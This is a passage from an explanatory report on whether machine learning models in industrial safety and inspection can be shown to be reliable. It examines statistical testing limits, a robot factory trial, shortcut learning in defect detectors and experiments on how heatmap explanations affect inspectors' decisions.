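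Conservative Bayesian inference, a method that researchers at City, University of London did much to develop, limits how much an assessor has to assume. She commits to one statement, for instance that she is 90 percent confident before testing that the trip's failure probability is at most 0.0001. The method then assumes the least favourable beliefs that fit the statement. Here that puts the whole 90 percent at exactly 0.0001, and the other 10 percent just above the limit of 0.001, where an inadequate trip is hardest to expose. After n demands without a failure:

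confidence that p ≤ 0.001 = 0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

Her confidence reaches 95 percent after 830 demands, compared with 2,995 in the simple calculation. If she had started only 50 percent confident, she would need 3,270, so a prior that weak doesn't reduce the testing needed. For a rate of one failure in a billion hours, she would still need about 95,000 years of testing, even if she started 90 percent confident that the rate was ten times better.

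The difficulty is justifying the 90 percent. If the trip runs on a page of hand-written logic, she can read the logic and look up how similar trips have performed. She can't read the rule inside a neural network, and a similar network trained on different data may behave differently. The method is therefore more useful for conventional software than for a black box.

Winther and Fredriksen name another partial remedy, bootstrapping, which Bishop and colleagues set out in 2021. The plant starts using the system on a small scale and extends its use as failure-free experience builds up, so at each stage it has to predict only the next stretch of operation. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, 1,000 failure-free hours give a 91 percent chance of running the next 100 without a failure, and a 99 percent chance for the next ten. Bootstrapping suits the compressor score, where an early failure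 means a wasted inspection or a fault that routine checks can still catch. It is a poor fit for an emergency trip unless the old trip stays in place while the new one builds up its record.

### Trains, cars and error rates

A French study, *Can we reconcile safety objectives with machine learning performances?* (Alecu, Bonnin and colleagues, 2022), worked through one example from the railway industry and one from the automotive industry. In both, machine learning fell far short of the performance that the safety objectives required.

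To see how such a gap arises, suppose a train passes 20 signals an hour and a camera model misreads one signal in 1,000. The model then makes a mistake about every 50 hours. SIL 4 allows at most one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, so if every mistake were dangerous, the model's error rate would have to fall by a factor of two million. Many mistakes are harmless, since the train just stops if the model reads green as red. But even if only one mistake in 100 were dangerous, the error rate would have to fall by a factor of 20,000.

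Alecu and colleagues question several ways of reducing the error rate. One is to combine a sequence of images. If the model misreads one image in 1,000 and its errors are independent, it will misread three in a row only once in a billion times. But the errors are not independent if fog affects all three images. Combining different models has a similar weakness, because fog makes images harder for all of them to read. Littlewood and Strigini found this weakness in systems that compare the outputs of several programs and take a vote. A model can also be set to give no answer when its confidence is low, but this helps only if its confidence is low in the cases it would get wrong and the train can respond safely without an answer.

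Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers, such as "red or yellow", with a guaranteed limit on how often the set leaves out the right one. The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the stored cases used to set up the method. A useful guarantee of one error in a billion also takes roughly a billion stored cases, so the method has the same problem as counting trials.

Models have improved much since 2022, so the gap has probably narrowed, but showing that it has closed still takes as many trials as before. Around 2022, regulators were still working out their approach to machine learning. In EPSF's *Artificial intelligence* (2023), a working group at the French rail safety authority described its conditions for authorising machine learning as initial thoughts and said that the authority had no expertise in the field.

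### A robot that succeeds 96 percent of the time

Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (10 November 2026) announced a Google DeepMind model for controlling robots. In a trial with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik, humanoid robots worked on production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the robots' arms and hands while another model tracked the workflow. According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), the robots picked up loose metal brackets and placed them in designated containers with a 96 percent success rate.

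That result is impressive for a proof of concept on working production lines, but it is incomplete as a reliability figure. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) reported in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that Google DeepMind had not disclosed the number of trials, their duration or the pace of the line. If the robots succeeded in 48 of 50 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be from 86 to 99.5 percent. With 960 successes in 1,000 attempts, the range would be about 95 to 97 percent.

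It is also unclear what counts as one attempt. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) gives the 96 percent as the rate for "pick-and-pack operations". If an operation means packing one bracket and a container needs ten, only about two thirds of containers would be filled without a mistake, assuming independent errors. If it means filling a whole container, 96 percent of them would be.

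Whatever the unit, the figure measures task success, so it doesn't show how often the robot fails dangerously. Dropping a bracket counts as a failure, even though a technician can just pick it up. If the robot puts the right bracket in the right container but hits the technician on the way, that counts as a success. The 4 percent of failures might therefore include no dangerous ones, and the 96 percent of successes might include some. A factory could reasonably accept several dropped brackets an hour, but no factory would accept dangerous failures at anything near that rate.

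A clean safety record in the trial would also have shown little about the robot's safety. If none of 50 attempts had hurt anyone, the 95 percent upper limit on the chance of harm per attempt would still be about 6 percent. After 1,000 harmless attempts it would be 0.3 percent, which could mean an injury every three or four hours on a line with 100 attempts an hour. Nobody expects the robot to be that dangerous, but that expectation rests on its speed, its strength and the safeguards around it, which the success rate doesn't measure. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the company's robotics models as able to detect people entering the work area and designed to stop for them, but adds that this feature "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

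## Whether an explanation is evidence of reliability

Testing takes a long time and covers only the conditions someone thought to test. Explanations are much quicker to produce, so people can be tempted to rely on them where tests are missing. If explanations repeatedly attribute a compressor model's warnings to vibration at a worn bearing, the next warning may seem trustworthy too.

### From good reasons to trust

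Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. The explanation shows what the model used.
2. An expert can judge whether those are the right reasons.
3. A model that uses the right reasons will keep working.

If all of this holds, a good explanation justifies trust in the model. People often judge a new colleague this way, but each step is less certain for a trained model.

An explanation can pass every test of faithfulness and still leave out most of what the model did. Rudin shows that, for one photograph of a dog, the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. The heatmaps show which parts of the picture the network used, but not how it used them.

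Some explanation methods build a second, simpler model that imitates the black box, but the second model can match the outputs while using different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Journalists fitted a simple model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin argues that COMPAS may have used only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. Similarly, an imitation of the compressor model might rely on motor current, which rises with load, even if the original model does not take it as an input.

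Experts need to know the causes behind a model's reasons to judge them, and without that knowledge they can wrongly reject a reason or wrongly act on it. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia once ranked patients with asthma as lower risk than other people. The ranking was accurate, although it looked like a blunder. Hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which kept more of them alive. A compressor model might likewise give the oldest machine a low risk score because the crew services it most often. An engineer might reject that reason as absurd and discard a correct prediction, or a planner might accept it and cancel the extra servicing, which would soon make the prediction false.

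Experts have also accepted reasoning that turned out to be wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because it seemed obvious that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials later showed that it did not.

McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, point out that explanation methods describe how a model produced an output but don't supply good reasons to believe or act on it. For example, a model might give vibration a large weight because that weight improved its results in training. The people who chose the data and approved the model have to justify relying on vibration.

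An explanation can be complete and match what experts know without showing that the model is reliable. For example, a model might consist of one rule that gives a warning when vibration exceeds 9 millimetres per second. The rule fully explains each warning, and every mechanic would agree that a worn bearing shakes. But the rule alone is not enough to tell how often its warnings will be right, because that depends on how often healthy machines at the plant also exceed the limit.

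### The four combinations

A model can be explained or opaque, and it can be reliable or unreliable. All four combinations occur in industry:

| | Reliable in use | Unreliable in use |
|---|---|---|
| Explained | A short rule on vibration, with a long record of correct warnings on a compressor that runs at steady load | The same rule at a plant that starts and stops its compressor several times a day, where every start shakes the machine |
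| Opaque | A camera network in a sealed, evenly lit box that has sorted hundreds of thousands of castings, while inspectors cut open a sample from each batch | A supplier's secret model that learned from other machines and misses lubrication faults |

The two explained systems use the same rule and have the same explanation; only the plant differs. An engineer therefore cannot tell from the explanation which system she has. She has to look at the plant and the record of warnings.

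People disagree most about the camera in the sealed box. Its record is good evidence of reliability while the box, the lamp and the castings stay the same. If the foundry switches to a shinier alloy, an engineer would want to know whether the network depends on reflections, which the record doesn't show.

Users of an opaque model may not learn that it is unreliable until they compare it with something else. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) reports that Google replaced the US Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with an outside company's black-box model during the 2018 California wildfires. Rudin mentions pollution models that rated highly polluted air as safe to breathe.

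### Right answers from the wrong clues

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up subtle cues from his owner. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, from the Berlin research institute BIFOLD, uses his name for models that get the right answer from irrelevant patterns. Such a pattern, also called a shortcut, predicts the answer in the available data but has no proper connection with the task, so the model can fail when the pattern changes.

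An ordinary test rarely exposes a shortcut, because the test pictures usually come from the same source as the training pictures and contain the same shortcut. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) reports that CLIP, a widely used image model, treated two pictures of garbage trucks as similar because both had a text logo in the lower left corner. A classifier built on CLIP sorted eight kinds of truck with 85.0 percent accuracy. When the researchers put a logo on every picture, accuracy fell to 80.5 percent. After they removed the parts of the network that responded most strongly to text, accuracy on the pictures with logos rose to 85.0 percent.

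Explanations work best for shortcuts like this one. The logo is in one place and clearly isn't a truck, so anyone who sees it highlighted knows what to try next.

A more careful test can sometimes reveal that a model relies on a shortcut, even without an explanation of its predictions. In the same study, a classifier for COVID-19 in chest X-rays was 88.6 percent accurate overall, but it gave false alarms for 40 percent of the patients without the disease in one of its two data sources. The underlying model had been comparing text printed on the scans. Splitting the results by source could reveal that something was wrong, but only to someone who knew which source each scan came from.

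### A defect detector that depended on noise

Kauffmann and colleagues also studied defect detection with MVTec-AD, a public collection of photographs of industrial products and materials. Defects are rare and varied, so detectors usually learn only from pictures of good items and flag anything that looks different.

One detector, D2Neighbors, is simple enough to write down. It compares a new picture with each stored picture of a good item, pixel by pixel, and adds up the squared differences. The anomaly score is roughly the smallest of these totals:

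anomaly score ≈ smallest total of (new pixel − stored pixel)², over all stored pictures

If the score is above a set limit, the detector reports a defect. It did surprisingly well on five of the 15 product categories: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood. Kauffmann and colleagues kept these five for the rest of the analysis. The average F1 score was 0.92, and the detector missed 4 percent of defects. The F1 score combines false alarms and missed defects in one number, with 1 as the best possible result:

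F1 = 2 × correct alarms / (2 × correct alarms + false alarms + missed defects)

The researchers then used a version of relevance propagation to draw heatmaps. The highlighted pixels were mostly on the real defects. Some of the score came from the background, but a busy inspector would probably have approved the heatmaps.

Such a heatmap can wrongly reassure people. Each picture has 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values, or 150,528 numbers. Suppose a scratch changes 500 of them by 0.2 each, while ordinary noise changes the rest by 0.01. Each number in the scratch then adds 0.04 to the score and each number in the background adds 0.0001, so the scratch is 400 times stronger on the heatmap. But the scratch adds 20 in total and the background adds 15, so over 40 percent of the score comes from pixels too faint to see.

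Kauffmann and colleagues found out what the background contributed by dividing the score among wave patterns. Any picture is a sum of such patterns, from broad ones that change slowly across the image to fine ones that change from one pixel to the next. The researchers added a step that converts the picture into these patterns and back again, which leaves the picture and the score unchanged. Relevance propagation can then stop at the patterns and calculate how much each pattern contributed to the score. The unexplained background contributions came mostly from the finest patterns, which had nothing to do with the defects.

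This suggested that the detector might fail if the fine detail changed. The original software had shrunk the photographs by a crude method that keeps some pixels and drops the rest, which leaves jagged detail. The researchers replaced it with a better method that smooths the result, as a plant might do in a routine software update. The F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of missed defects rose from 4 to 26 percent.

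In the invented example, suppose the limit is 30. The scratched item scores 35, so the detector catches it. If smoother resizing improves the pictures but halves the background's contribution from 15 to 7.5, the same item scores 27.5 and the detector misses it. BIFOLD notes that a drop in noise can make such a model treat everything as normal, so no burst of false alarms would warn the plant.

Kauffmann and colleagues also tried other ways of measuring the differences, as well as PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector that compares features from a neural network. They repaired both main detectors by blurring each picture slightly before scoring it:

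| Detector | F1 with the original resizing | F1 with the smoother resizing |
|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors, absolute differences | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| D2Neighbors, squared differences | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| D2Neighbors, fourth powers of differences | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| D2Neighbors, squared differences, with blur | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| PatchCore, with blur | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The ranking of the three unblurred versions of D2Neighbors reversed after the change, so a buyer who chose the one with the best test score would have picked the one that later did worst. Raising the differences to a higher power gives large differences more weight, so the faint background matters less.

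The explanation revealed a weakness that the ordinary test had missed and suggested a repair that worked. A pixel heatmap, the usual kind of explanation, would not have been enough. It can show that a detector responds to the right place without showing what it responds to there or how much the rest of the picture contributes. The analysts had to examine fine detail to see the problem.

It also took a second test to show how serious the problem was, because the frequency analysis did not give the figure of 26 percent. An engineer who tried several resizing methods would have found the same drop without any explanation, though she would have needed some reason to suspect the resizing software. The change was simulated, so although the study shows how a detector can fail, it does not measure how often detectors fail in factories.

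### How much a good heatmap is worth

An explanation is evidence of reliability to the extent that a sound model is more likely than a flawed one to produce it. Suppose an engineer believes that one in five inspection models relies on a shortcut. Suppose also that heatmaps look right for 95 percent of sound models and for 60 percent of models with a shortcut, since many shortcuts don't show up on a heatmap. These figures are made up, but they show how the reasoning works. If the heatmaps look right:

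chance of a shortcut = 0.2 × 0.60 / (0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 14 percent

If they look wrong:

chance of a shortcut = 0.2 × 0.40 / (0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 67 percent

A good heatmap lowers the engineer's estimate of the chance that the model uses a shortcut only from 20 to 14 percent, while a bad one more than triples it. Explanations are therefore much better evidence for rejecting or repairing a model than for accepting one. Even a model that uses no shortcut can have a high error rate.

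### Explaining a current trace

Explanations can also improve a model that has no obvious shortcut. In *Explainable AI to Improve Machine Learning Reliability for Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jutte and Odyurt (2026) trained a neural network to identify whether a small computing board was running normally, with a faulty cooling fan, or with an unstable and insufficient voltage supply. The network's input was 100 consecutive readings of the electric current that the board drew while it processed images.

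An attribution for each of 100 readings would be hard to interpret, since a single value of the current means little by itself. Jutte and Odyurt instead split the signal into parts that an engineer would recognise:

current = level + peaks + scale × (slow variation + fast variation)

The level is the average current over a stretch of similar behaviour. Five parts give only 32 combinations, so they could calculate the SHAP values exactly. To remove a part, they replaced it with the same part from another recording, because a signal with no fast variation would be unrealistic.

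The level mattered most, and the network tended to make mistakes when the level's contribution dropped. In most of its errors, it confused normal running with the faulty fan. The ranges of current drawn in the two conditions overlapped, so a short window with only one level was often ambiguous. Jutte and Odyurt suspected that a longer window would include several levels and give the network more information. Accuracy rose from 83.78 percent with windows of 100 readings to 87.9 percent with 200 and 92.3 percent with 400.

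The explanation helped the developers guess why the network was failing, and they then measured whether the guess was right. It did not support any claim that the network was reliable. Suggesting causes of failure that developers can then test is probably the best current use of explanations in industry.

The accuracy figures behind the gain rest on much less independent evidence than the number of windows suggests, because the test recordings came from three of the experiment's 24 scenarios and neighbouring windows shared most of their readings. Jutte and Odyurt also used the same recordings to diagnose the problem and to measure the improvement. The experiment doesn't show, as they claim, that choosing settings with the help of explanations makes a model more reliable and better at handling unseen data. They recommend comparing the approach with automated tuning, which might have found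 the longer window without any explanation. A plant would also have to wait four times as long to fill the first window.

### Does an interpretable model cost accuracy?

Rudin would avoid most of these difficulties by not explaining black boxes at all. She argues that if an explanation matched the black box perfectly, the plant could use the explanation as its model and wouldn't need the black box. If it matches in only 90 percent of cases, the user doesn't know which cases it gets wrong.

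*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the *Hastings Center Report*, replies that even an approximate explanation can improve a user's working understanding of a system. That seems right for a developer who tests each suggestion, as Jutte and Odyurt did, but it is less reassuring for a planner who has only one explanation for one compressor.

Rudin disputes the usual objection to her view, calling it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, particularly when the data are tables of meaningful measurements. Her best industrial evidence comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, which used data including free-text trouble tickets and cable records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent. The team made larger gains by reading the models to find and correct faults in the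 data. Its most accurate predictors were simple models improved in this way.

A small difference in accuracy between two models is hard to detect in a plant with few faults. Suppose an interpretable model misses 6 percent of faults and a black box misses 4 percent. An engineer who tested each model on a separate set of faults would need about 1,900 faults per model to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Testing both models on the same recordings would reduce that number, but few plants have anywhere near 1,900 faults to test on. A supplier who justifies a black box by a two-point advantage may therefore not know whether the advantage is real.

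Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define for images, though she thinks designers can build some of it in without losing accuracy. The MVTec results can be read as evidence for or against her view. D2Neighbors matched PatchCore at 0.92 without any neural network, but only on categories that the researchers had kept because D2Neighbors did well on them, and PatchCore was ahead once both used the blur. D2Neighbors also shows that a one-line formula can have a weakness that is hard to see, because nobody can follow 150,528 differences in their head.

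An interpretable model has practical advantages that a test score doesn't measure. If a mechanic hears a grinding noise, the planner can look at a short decision tree, see that it has no input for sound, and treat the noise as new information. If the model is a black box that takes dozens of readings, she can't easily tell how much of the problem its output already reflects.

Interpretable structure can also help engineers find a model's worst case. *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) proposes judging safety by maximum deviation, the largest gap between a model's output and that of a trusted reference model. Suppose the new compressor model and the plant's existing rules are both decision trees with eight outcomes. An engineer can find the largest gap by checking at most 64 pairs of outcomes, one from each tree. She can't do this by hand for a large neural network. The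 existing rules may also be wrong, so a small gap doesn't prove that the new model is right.

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* complains that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model. A buyer can at least ask the supplier to build one and report its results alongside those of the model on offer.

### Trust without an explanation

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, but they had good evidence that it did, and patients would have gained nothing by waiting for an explanation. Some philosophers and medical ethicists defend black-box models on similar grounds. They argue that if a model's accuracy is well established, insisting on a simpler and less accurate one means more missed diagnoses.

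Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, base their argument on computational reliabilism, which holds that people are justified in believing a system's results if a reliable process produced them. The idea comes from *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018), a paper on computer simulations. That paper lists four sources of support for reliability: checks of results against known solutions and experiments, tests of whether results hold when the model's assumptions change, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

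This is a sensible account of why the foundry trusts the camera in the sealed box, but the theory doesn't specify how long the history must be. Its formal definition requires only that a reliable system's next results be more likely to be trustworthy than those of an unreliable system that has been lucky so far. The foundry still has to count trials to find out how much more likely they are.

Durán and Jongsma also argue, too strongly, that explanations only move the problem, because the program that explains a black box is opaque too. Anyone can follow the SHAP calculation for two readings, and an engineer can try an explanation tool on a rule she wrote herself, though she does have to test the tool as well as the model. Durán and Jongsma are also not entirely consistent about transparency. They say that computational reliabilism does not require it, but later call it "necessary, although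 not sufficient" for establishing an algorithm's reliability.

In a later chapter of *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) explains why accuracy alone is not enough. In 2016 two computer scientists trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from other people. It scored about 0.95 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, which suggests that the first network had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán argues that facial traits cannot justify calling someone a criminal, however well the network scores.

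He therefore looks for three types of evidence: technical performance, agreement with scientific practice, and acceptance by the relevant research community. The second type gives explanations a role again. To judge whether a casting model agrees with metallurgy, an engineer has to know something about which inputs affect its predictions, and an explanation may be her only way to find out. He and the supporters of explanations therefore disagree fairly little. Both want testing and expert scrutiny, and they differ mainly over how much weight to give an explanation.

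Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) argue in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* that clinicians may reasonably prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes, and that designers should take this into account. They are responding to the charge that this preference is a "lethal prejudice". Control room operators might have the same preference if they have to defend each shutdown to a manager. But their preference is a weak reason to give up a more accurate model that would prevent injuries.

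Accuracy doesn't settle what to do, either. Durán and Jongsma describe two doctors who receive the same reliable warning that a premature baby may develop an infection. One gives antibiotics at once, and the other waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) discuss this difference between being justified in believing a result and being justified in acting on it in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, and still see reasons for fear. A planner with a well-tested score of 0.6 must similarly decide whether to stop the compressor tonight or on Sunday.

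### Useful, insufficient and sometimes harmful

Safety engineers ordinarily check software against a written specification. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) points out that a learned model often has no clear specification. An explanation can partly make up for this by showing what the model has learned, which engineers can then compare with what they wanted. The paper concludes that explanations are valuable for assuring safety but not sufficient, and that an interpretable model is preferable if it performs about as well. This position fits the MVTec case best, because the frequency analysis gave engineers something specific to test and repair, and the test results showed whether the repair had worked.

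Explanations can also do harm. McDermid and colleagues warn that people will trust a system more than they should if its makers present an explanation as more rigorous or complete than it is. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026) say in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that a poor explanation could do more harm than a black-box prediction with no explanation, for example if it is unfaithful, unstable, irrelevant to the user or selected to suit the supplier.

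In one of their examples, a judge throws out a plea agreement after seeing that a risk model's most important inputs were the defendant's unstable employment and criminal record, even though the model predicted a low risk. A planner could make the same mistake with a compressor score of 0.2. If the screen lists bearing vibration as the largest contributor, she may order an inspection of a machine she would have left running had she seen only the score.

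In another example, a manufacturer explains a self-driving car's accident by pointing to poor road conditions and human error. Both may have contributed, but the explanation leaves out the car's delayed braking. A supplier whose model missed a bearing fault could similarly blame a noisy sensor and not mention the load range missing from the model's training data. Every statement in such an explanation can be true, so checking it for faithfulness would not reveal the omission.

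These examples are illustrations, not measurements. Martens and colleagues draw on their experience as researchers and practitioners, and call for studies of how often each problem occurs and how serious it is.

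## How explanations change the decisions of operators and inspectors

Researchers have measured some of the ways explanations change people's decisions. In the most informative experiments, all participants judge the same items with help from the same model, but only some see an explanation.

### Following a model at the right times

A person relies on a model appropriately if she follows it when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. Trust is an attitude towards the model, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. An inspector may say that she distrusts a camera system and still approve whatever it approves, because she has only ten seconds before the next casting arrives. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, notes that heatmaps have often raised people's reported trust without improving their decisions.

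Operators and inspectors can rely on a machine too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which leads people to act on false alarms and miss faults that the machine did not flag. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is right.

For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to approve a casting, both directions matter:

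share of right decisions = a × F + (1 − a) × R

Here a is the share of the model's predictions that are right, F is how often the person follows right predictions, and R is how often she overrules wrong ones. If the model is right 95 percent of the time, an inspector who always follows it makes 95 percent of her decisions correctly. Another who follows 97 percent of right predictions and overrules 60 percent of wrong ones also gets about 95 percent, but only the second inspector catches any of the model's mistakes. Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference, so a plant has to measure F and R separately.

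### Circuit boards at Siemens

The best industrial evidence comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), which reports a 2021 experiment with 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. The workers had almost 14 years' experience on average. Each judged pictures of the same 200 circuit boards, 28 of which had a missing, wrong or faulty component, for a total of 9,600 assessments.

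The researchers randomly assigned the workers to two groups. For each board, both groups saw a reference picture of a faultless board and the same quality score from 0 to 100, where a score below 90 suggested a defect. One group also saw a heatmap of the suspected defect. All the workers knew that the model could make mistakes, but not how often it did. They had 35 minutes, or about ten seconds per board.

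The same paper describes a second experiment, in which 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays.

| | Factory, score only | Factory, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 22 | 26 | 61 | 52 |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Balanced accuracy of the model alone | 95.6% | 95.6% | 82.2% | 82.2% |
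| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

In the factory, heatmaps raised workers' balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0). Workers took about five seconds per board whether they saw heatmaps or only the score. Those who saw only the score did worse than the model would have done alone, but 19 of the 26 workers who saw heatmaps beat the model.

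Most of the gain came from workers overruling the model less often when it was right. The model was right on 195 of the 200 boards. On average, a worker with only the score wrongly overruled it about 13 times, and a worker with heatmaps did so about three times. Heatmaps also helped workers catch the model's mistakes, but this prevented only about half an error per worker, because the model made only five mistakes.

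The figures of 96.9 and 86.4 percent therefore come from five boards, three with false alarms and two with missed defects. Workers with heatmaps overruled the model in 126 of 130 judgements of these boards, and workers without heatmaps did so in 95 of 110. The groups clearly differed on these boards, but five mistakes are too few to represent all the ways an inspection model can fail.

Senoner and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance. They excluded six workers who ran out of time, five of whom had no heatmaps, which could have biased the comparison. When they included all the excluded workers, the gain in balanced accuracy was 8.1 points, so the exclusions do not explain the result. One of the researchers had funding from Siemens. The defect rate is a bigger concern for other plants, because 14 percent of the boards were defective, far more than inspectors normally see. A worker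 who expects one defect in a thousand boards may look less carefully at each heatmap.

### Why the radiologists were different

The radiologists also made better decisions overall with heatmaps, but they overruled fewer of the model's mistakes. Heatmaps made them more willing to agree with the model, whether it was right or wrong. Because the model was right on 45 of the 50 X-rays, agreeing more often raised their share of right decisions from about 71 to 79 percent, by the formula above.

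The drop in overruling, from 57.7 to 50.8 percent, is again based on only five mistakes by the model. Even if all the judgements were independent, a difference of that size could be due to chance. The experiment doesn't show that heatmaps made radiologists worse at catching errors, but it gives no sign that they helped.

One likely reason for the contrast is that factory workers could check the heatmaps more easily than radiologists could. A worker can compare the coloured spot with the same spot on the reference picture and see whether a component is missing. A radiologist has no such reference, because healthy chests vary widely. The heatmap shows which area was relevant to the network's prediction, but the radiologist still has to decide whether the shadow there is a lesion.

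### Explaining the model or pointing at the defect

The factory workers may have done better simply because the heatmap showed them where to look, rather than because they understood the model's reasoning. The model compared each picture with pictures of faultless boards, and the heatmap coloured the places that differed, so the explanation of a low score also pointed to the suspected defect.

Senoner and colleagues say that the heatmap adds no information from the AI's perspective, since the score stays the same. But it shows a worker with ten seconds to inspect a crowded board where to look, which the score does not. She could use it without knowing anything about the model.

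A further experiment by Senoner and colleagues supports this reading. They gave the same boards to people recruited online who had no expertise in inspection. Balanced accuracy was 72.4 percent with no AI, 81.4 percent with the score, and 87.6 percent with the score and heatmaps. Heatmaps added 6.3 points, not much less than the 7.7 points they added for factory workers. If heatmaps worked mainly by letting experts compare the model's explanations with their own knowledge, the online group should have gained much less. The comparison is imperfect because the online group also had more room to improve.

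A better test would add a third group whose pictures had a box around the suspected defect, drawn by a separate program that did not use the model's score. If that group did as well as the heatmap group, the benefit would come from showing people where to look.

The difference may not matter to the factory as long as workers find more defects, but it matters a lot to a planner who gets a list of SHAP values for a compressor. "Vibration contributed 0.50" doesn't point to anything she can inspect in five seconds. Senoner and colleagues call for separate experiments on explanations of this kind. Until somebody runs them, the Siemens result is weak evidence that such a list would help.

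### When the highlight is in the wrong place

If heatmaps help by showing people where to look, a heatmap that marks the wrong place should do harm. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) tested this in a simulated chocolate factory. Participants had up to five seconds to decide whether a mould of 81 chocolate bars contained a faulty one. Before each mould appeared, a message showed whether the AI had found a fault. In half of the experiment, a red box also marked the supposed fault.

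The researchers simulated the AI by writing the messages and placing the boxes themselves, so they could control every type of mistake. The system was fully right in 70 percent of trials. In another 10 percent, it correctly reported a fault but put the box around an intact bar.

They ran the experiment twice, with 30 different people each time. The second version used only the fault that was hardest to see, and produced these error rates:

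| What the simulated AI did | Errors with the message only | Errors with the message and box |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a fault and boxed it | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Reported a fault but boxed an intact bar | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Missed a fault | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| Reported a fault in an intact mould | 9.5% | 6.7% |
| Correctly reported no fault | 2.8% | 2.2% |

Only the first two differences were statistically significant. The easier version had the same pattern. Correct boxes cut errors from 19.3 to 5.0 percent, and misplaced boxes raised them from 17.2 to 27.4 percent.

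When a box was misplaced, people checked it, saw an intact bar and often concluded that the whole mould was fine. They were not blindly trusting the system, because the message "faulty" was correct and accepting it without looking would have led to the right decision. Eye tracking supports this account. Participants spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould when the box was misplaced, compared with 2.6 seconds when there was no box, and they looked at the real fault in 54 percent of trials, compared with 75 percent.

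A bad explanation can therefore make people reject a good prediction. This is a particular risk in industry because operators often do not distinguish the model from the tool that explains it, according to *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from the European research project EXPLAIN. An inspector who sees one system on one screen may treat a misplaced patch on a heatmap as proof that the network is wrong, whereas an engineer knows that the heatmap software can fail while the network is right. Bad explanations also occur outside simulations, as the wafer audit showed when it found a network whose heatmaps marked nearly the same corner whatever the defect.

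Highlights can still be worth having if they are usually right. In the second version, correct boxes prevented about 31 errors per 100 faulty moulds, and misplaced boxes added about 25. At those rates, more than half of the boxes would have to be misplaced before they did more harm than good. This assumes that people would react to each box the same way even if the boxes were often wrong, which is doubtful. It also treats all faults as equally serious. If the boxes tend to be misplaced on the rarest and most dangerous defects, a plant could be worse off even if far fewer were misplaced.

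The participants were students, and two thirds of the moulds contained a fault, so the percentages will not apply to a real production line. The basic effect probably will, since Müller and colleagues cite similar results from luggage screening and medicine. In one mammography study, marks on healthy tissue led readers to conclude that a patient with cancer was cancer-free. Müller and colleagues also cite research in which the most reliable and noticeable marks helped people most but also made them most likely to miss anything unmarked.

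### Evidence from 68 studies

The Siemens result is more favourable than most of the research. Müller reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps, 47 of which compared people who had heatmaps with people who had no explanation. Heatmaps improved some aspect of performance in 26 of the 47, made no difference in 33 and made it worse in 14. These counts overlap because one study could find different effects in different conditions, so they do not measure how large or consistent the effects were.

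How much heatmaps helped people depended heavily on the task. They helped most consistently when people had to find out whether a model relied on a shortcut. They rarely helped people classify images themselves, and even experts, such as doctors reading medical scans and specialists looking for mines in sonar images, usually did no better with heatmaps.

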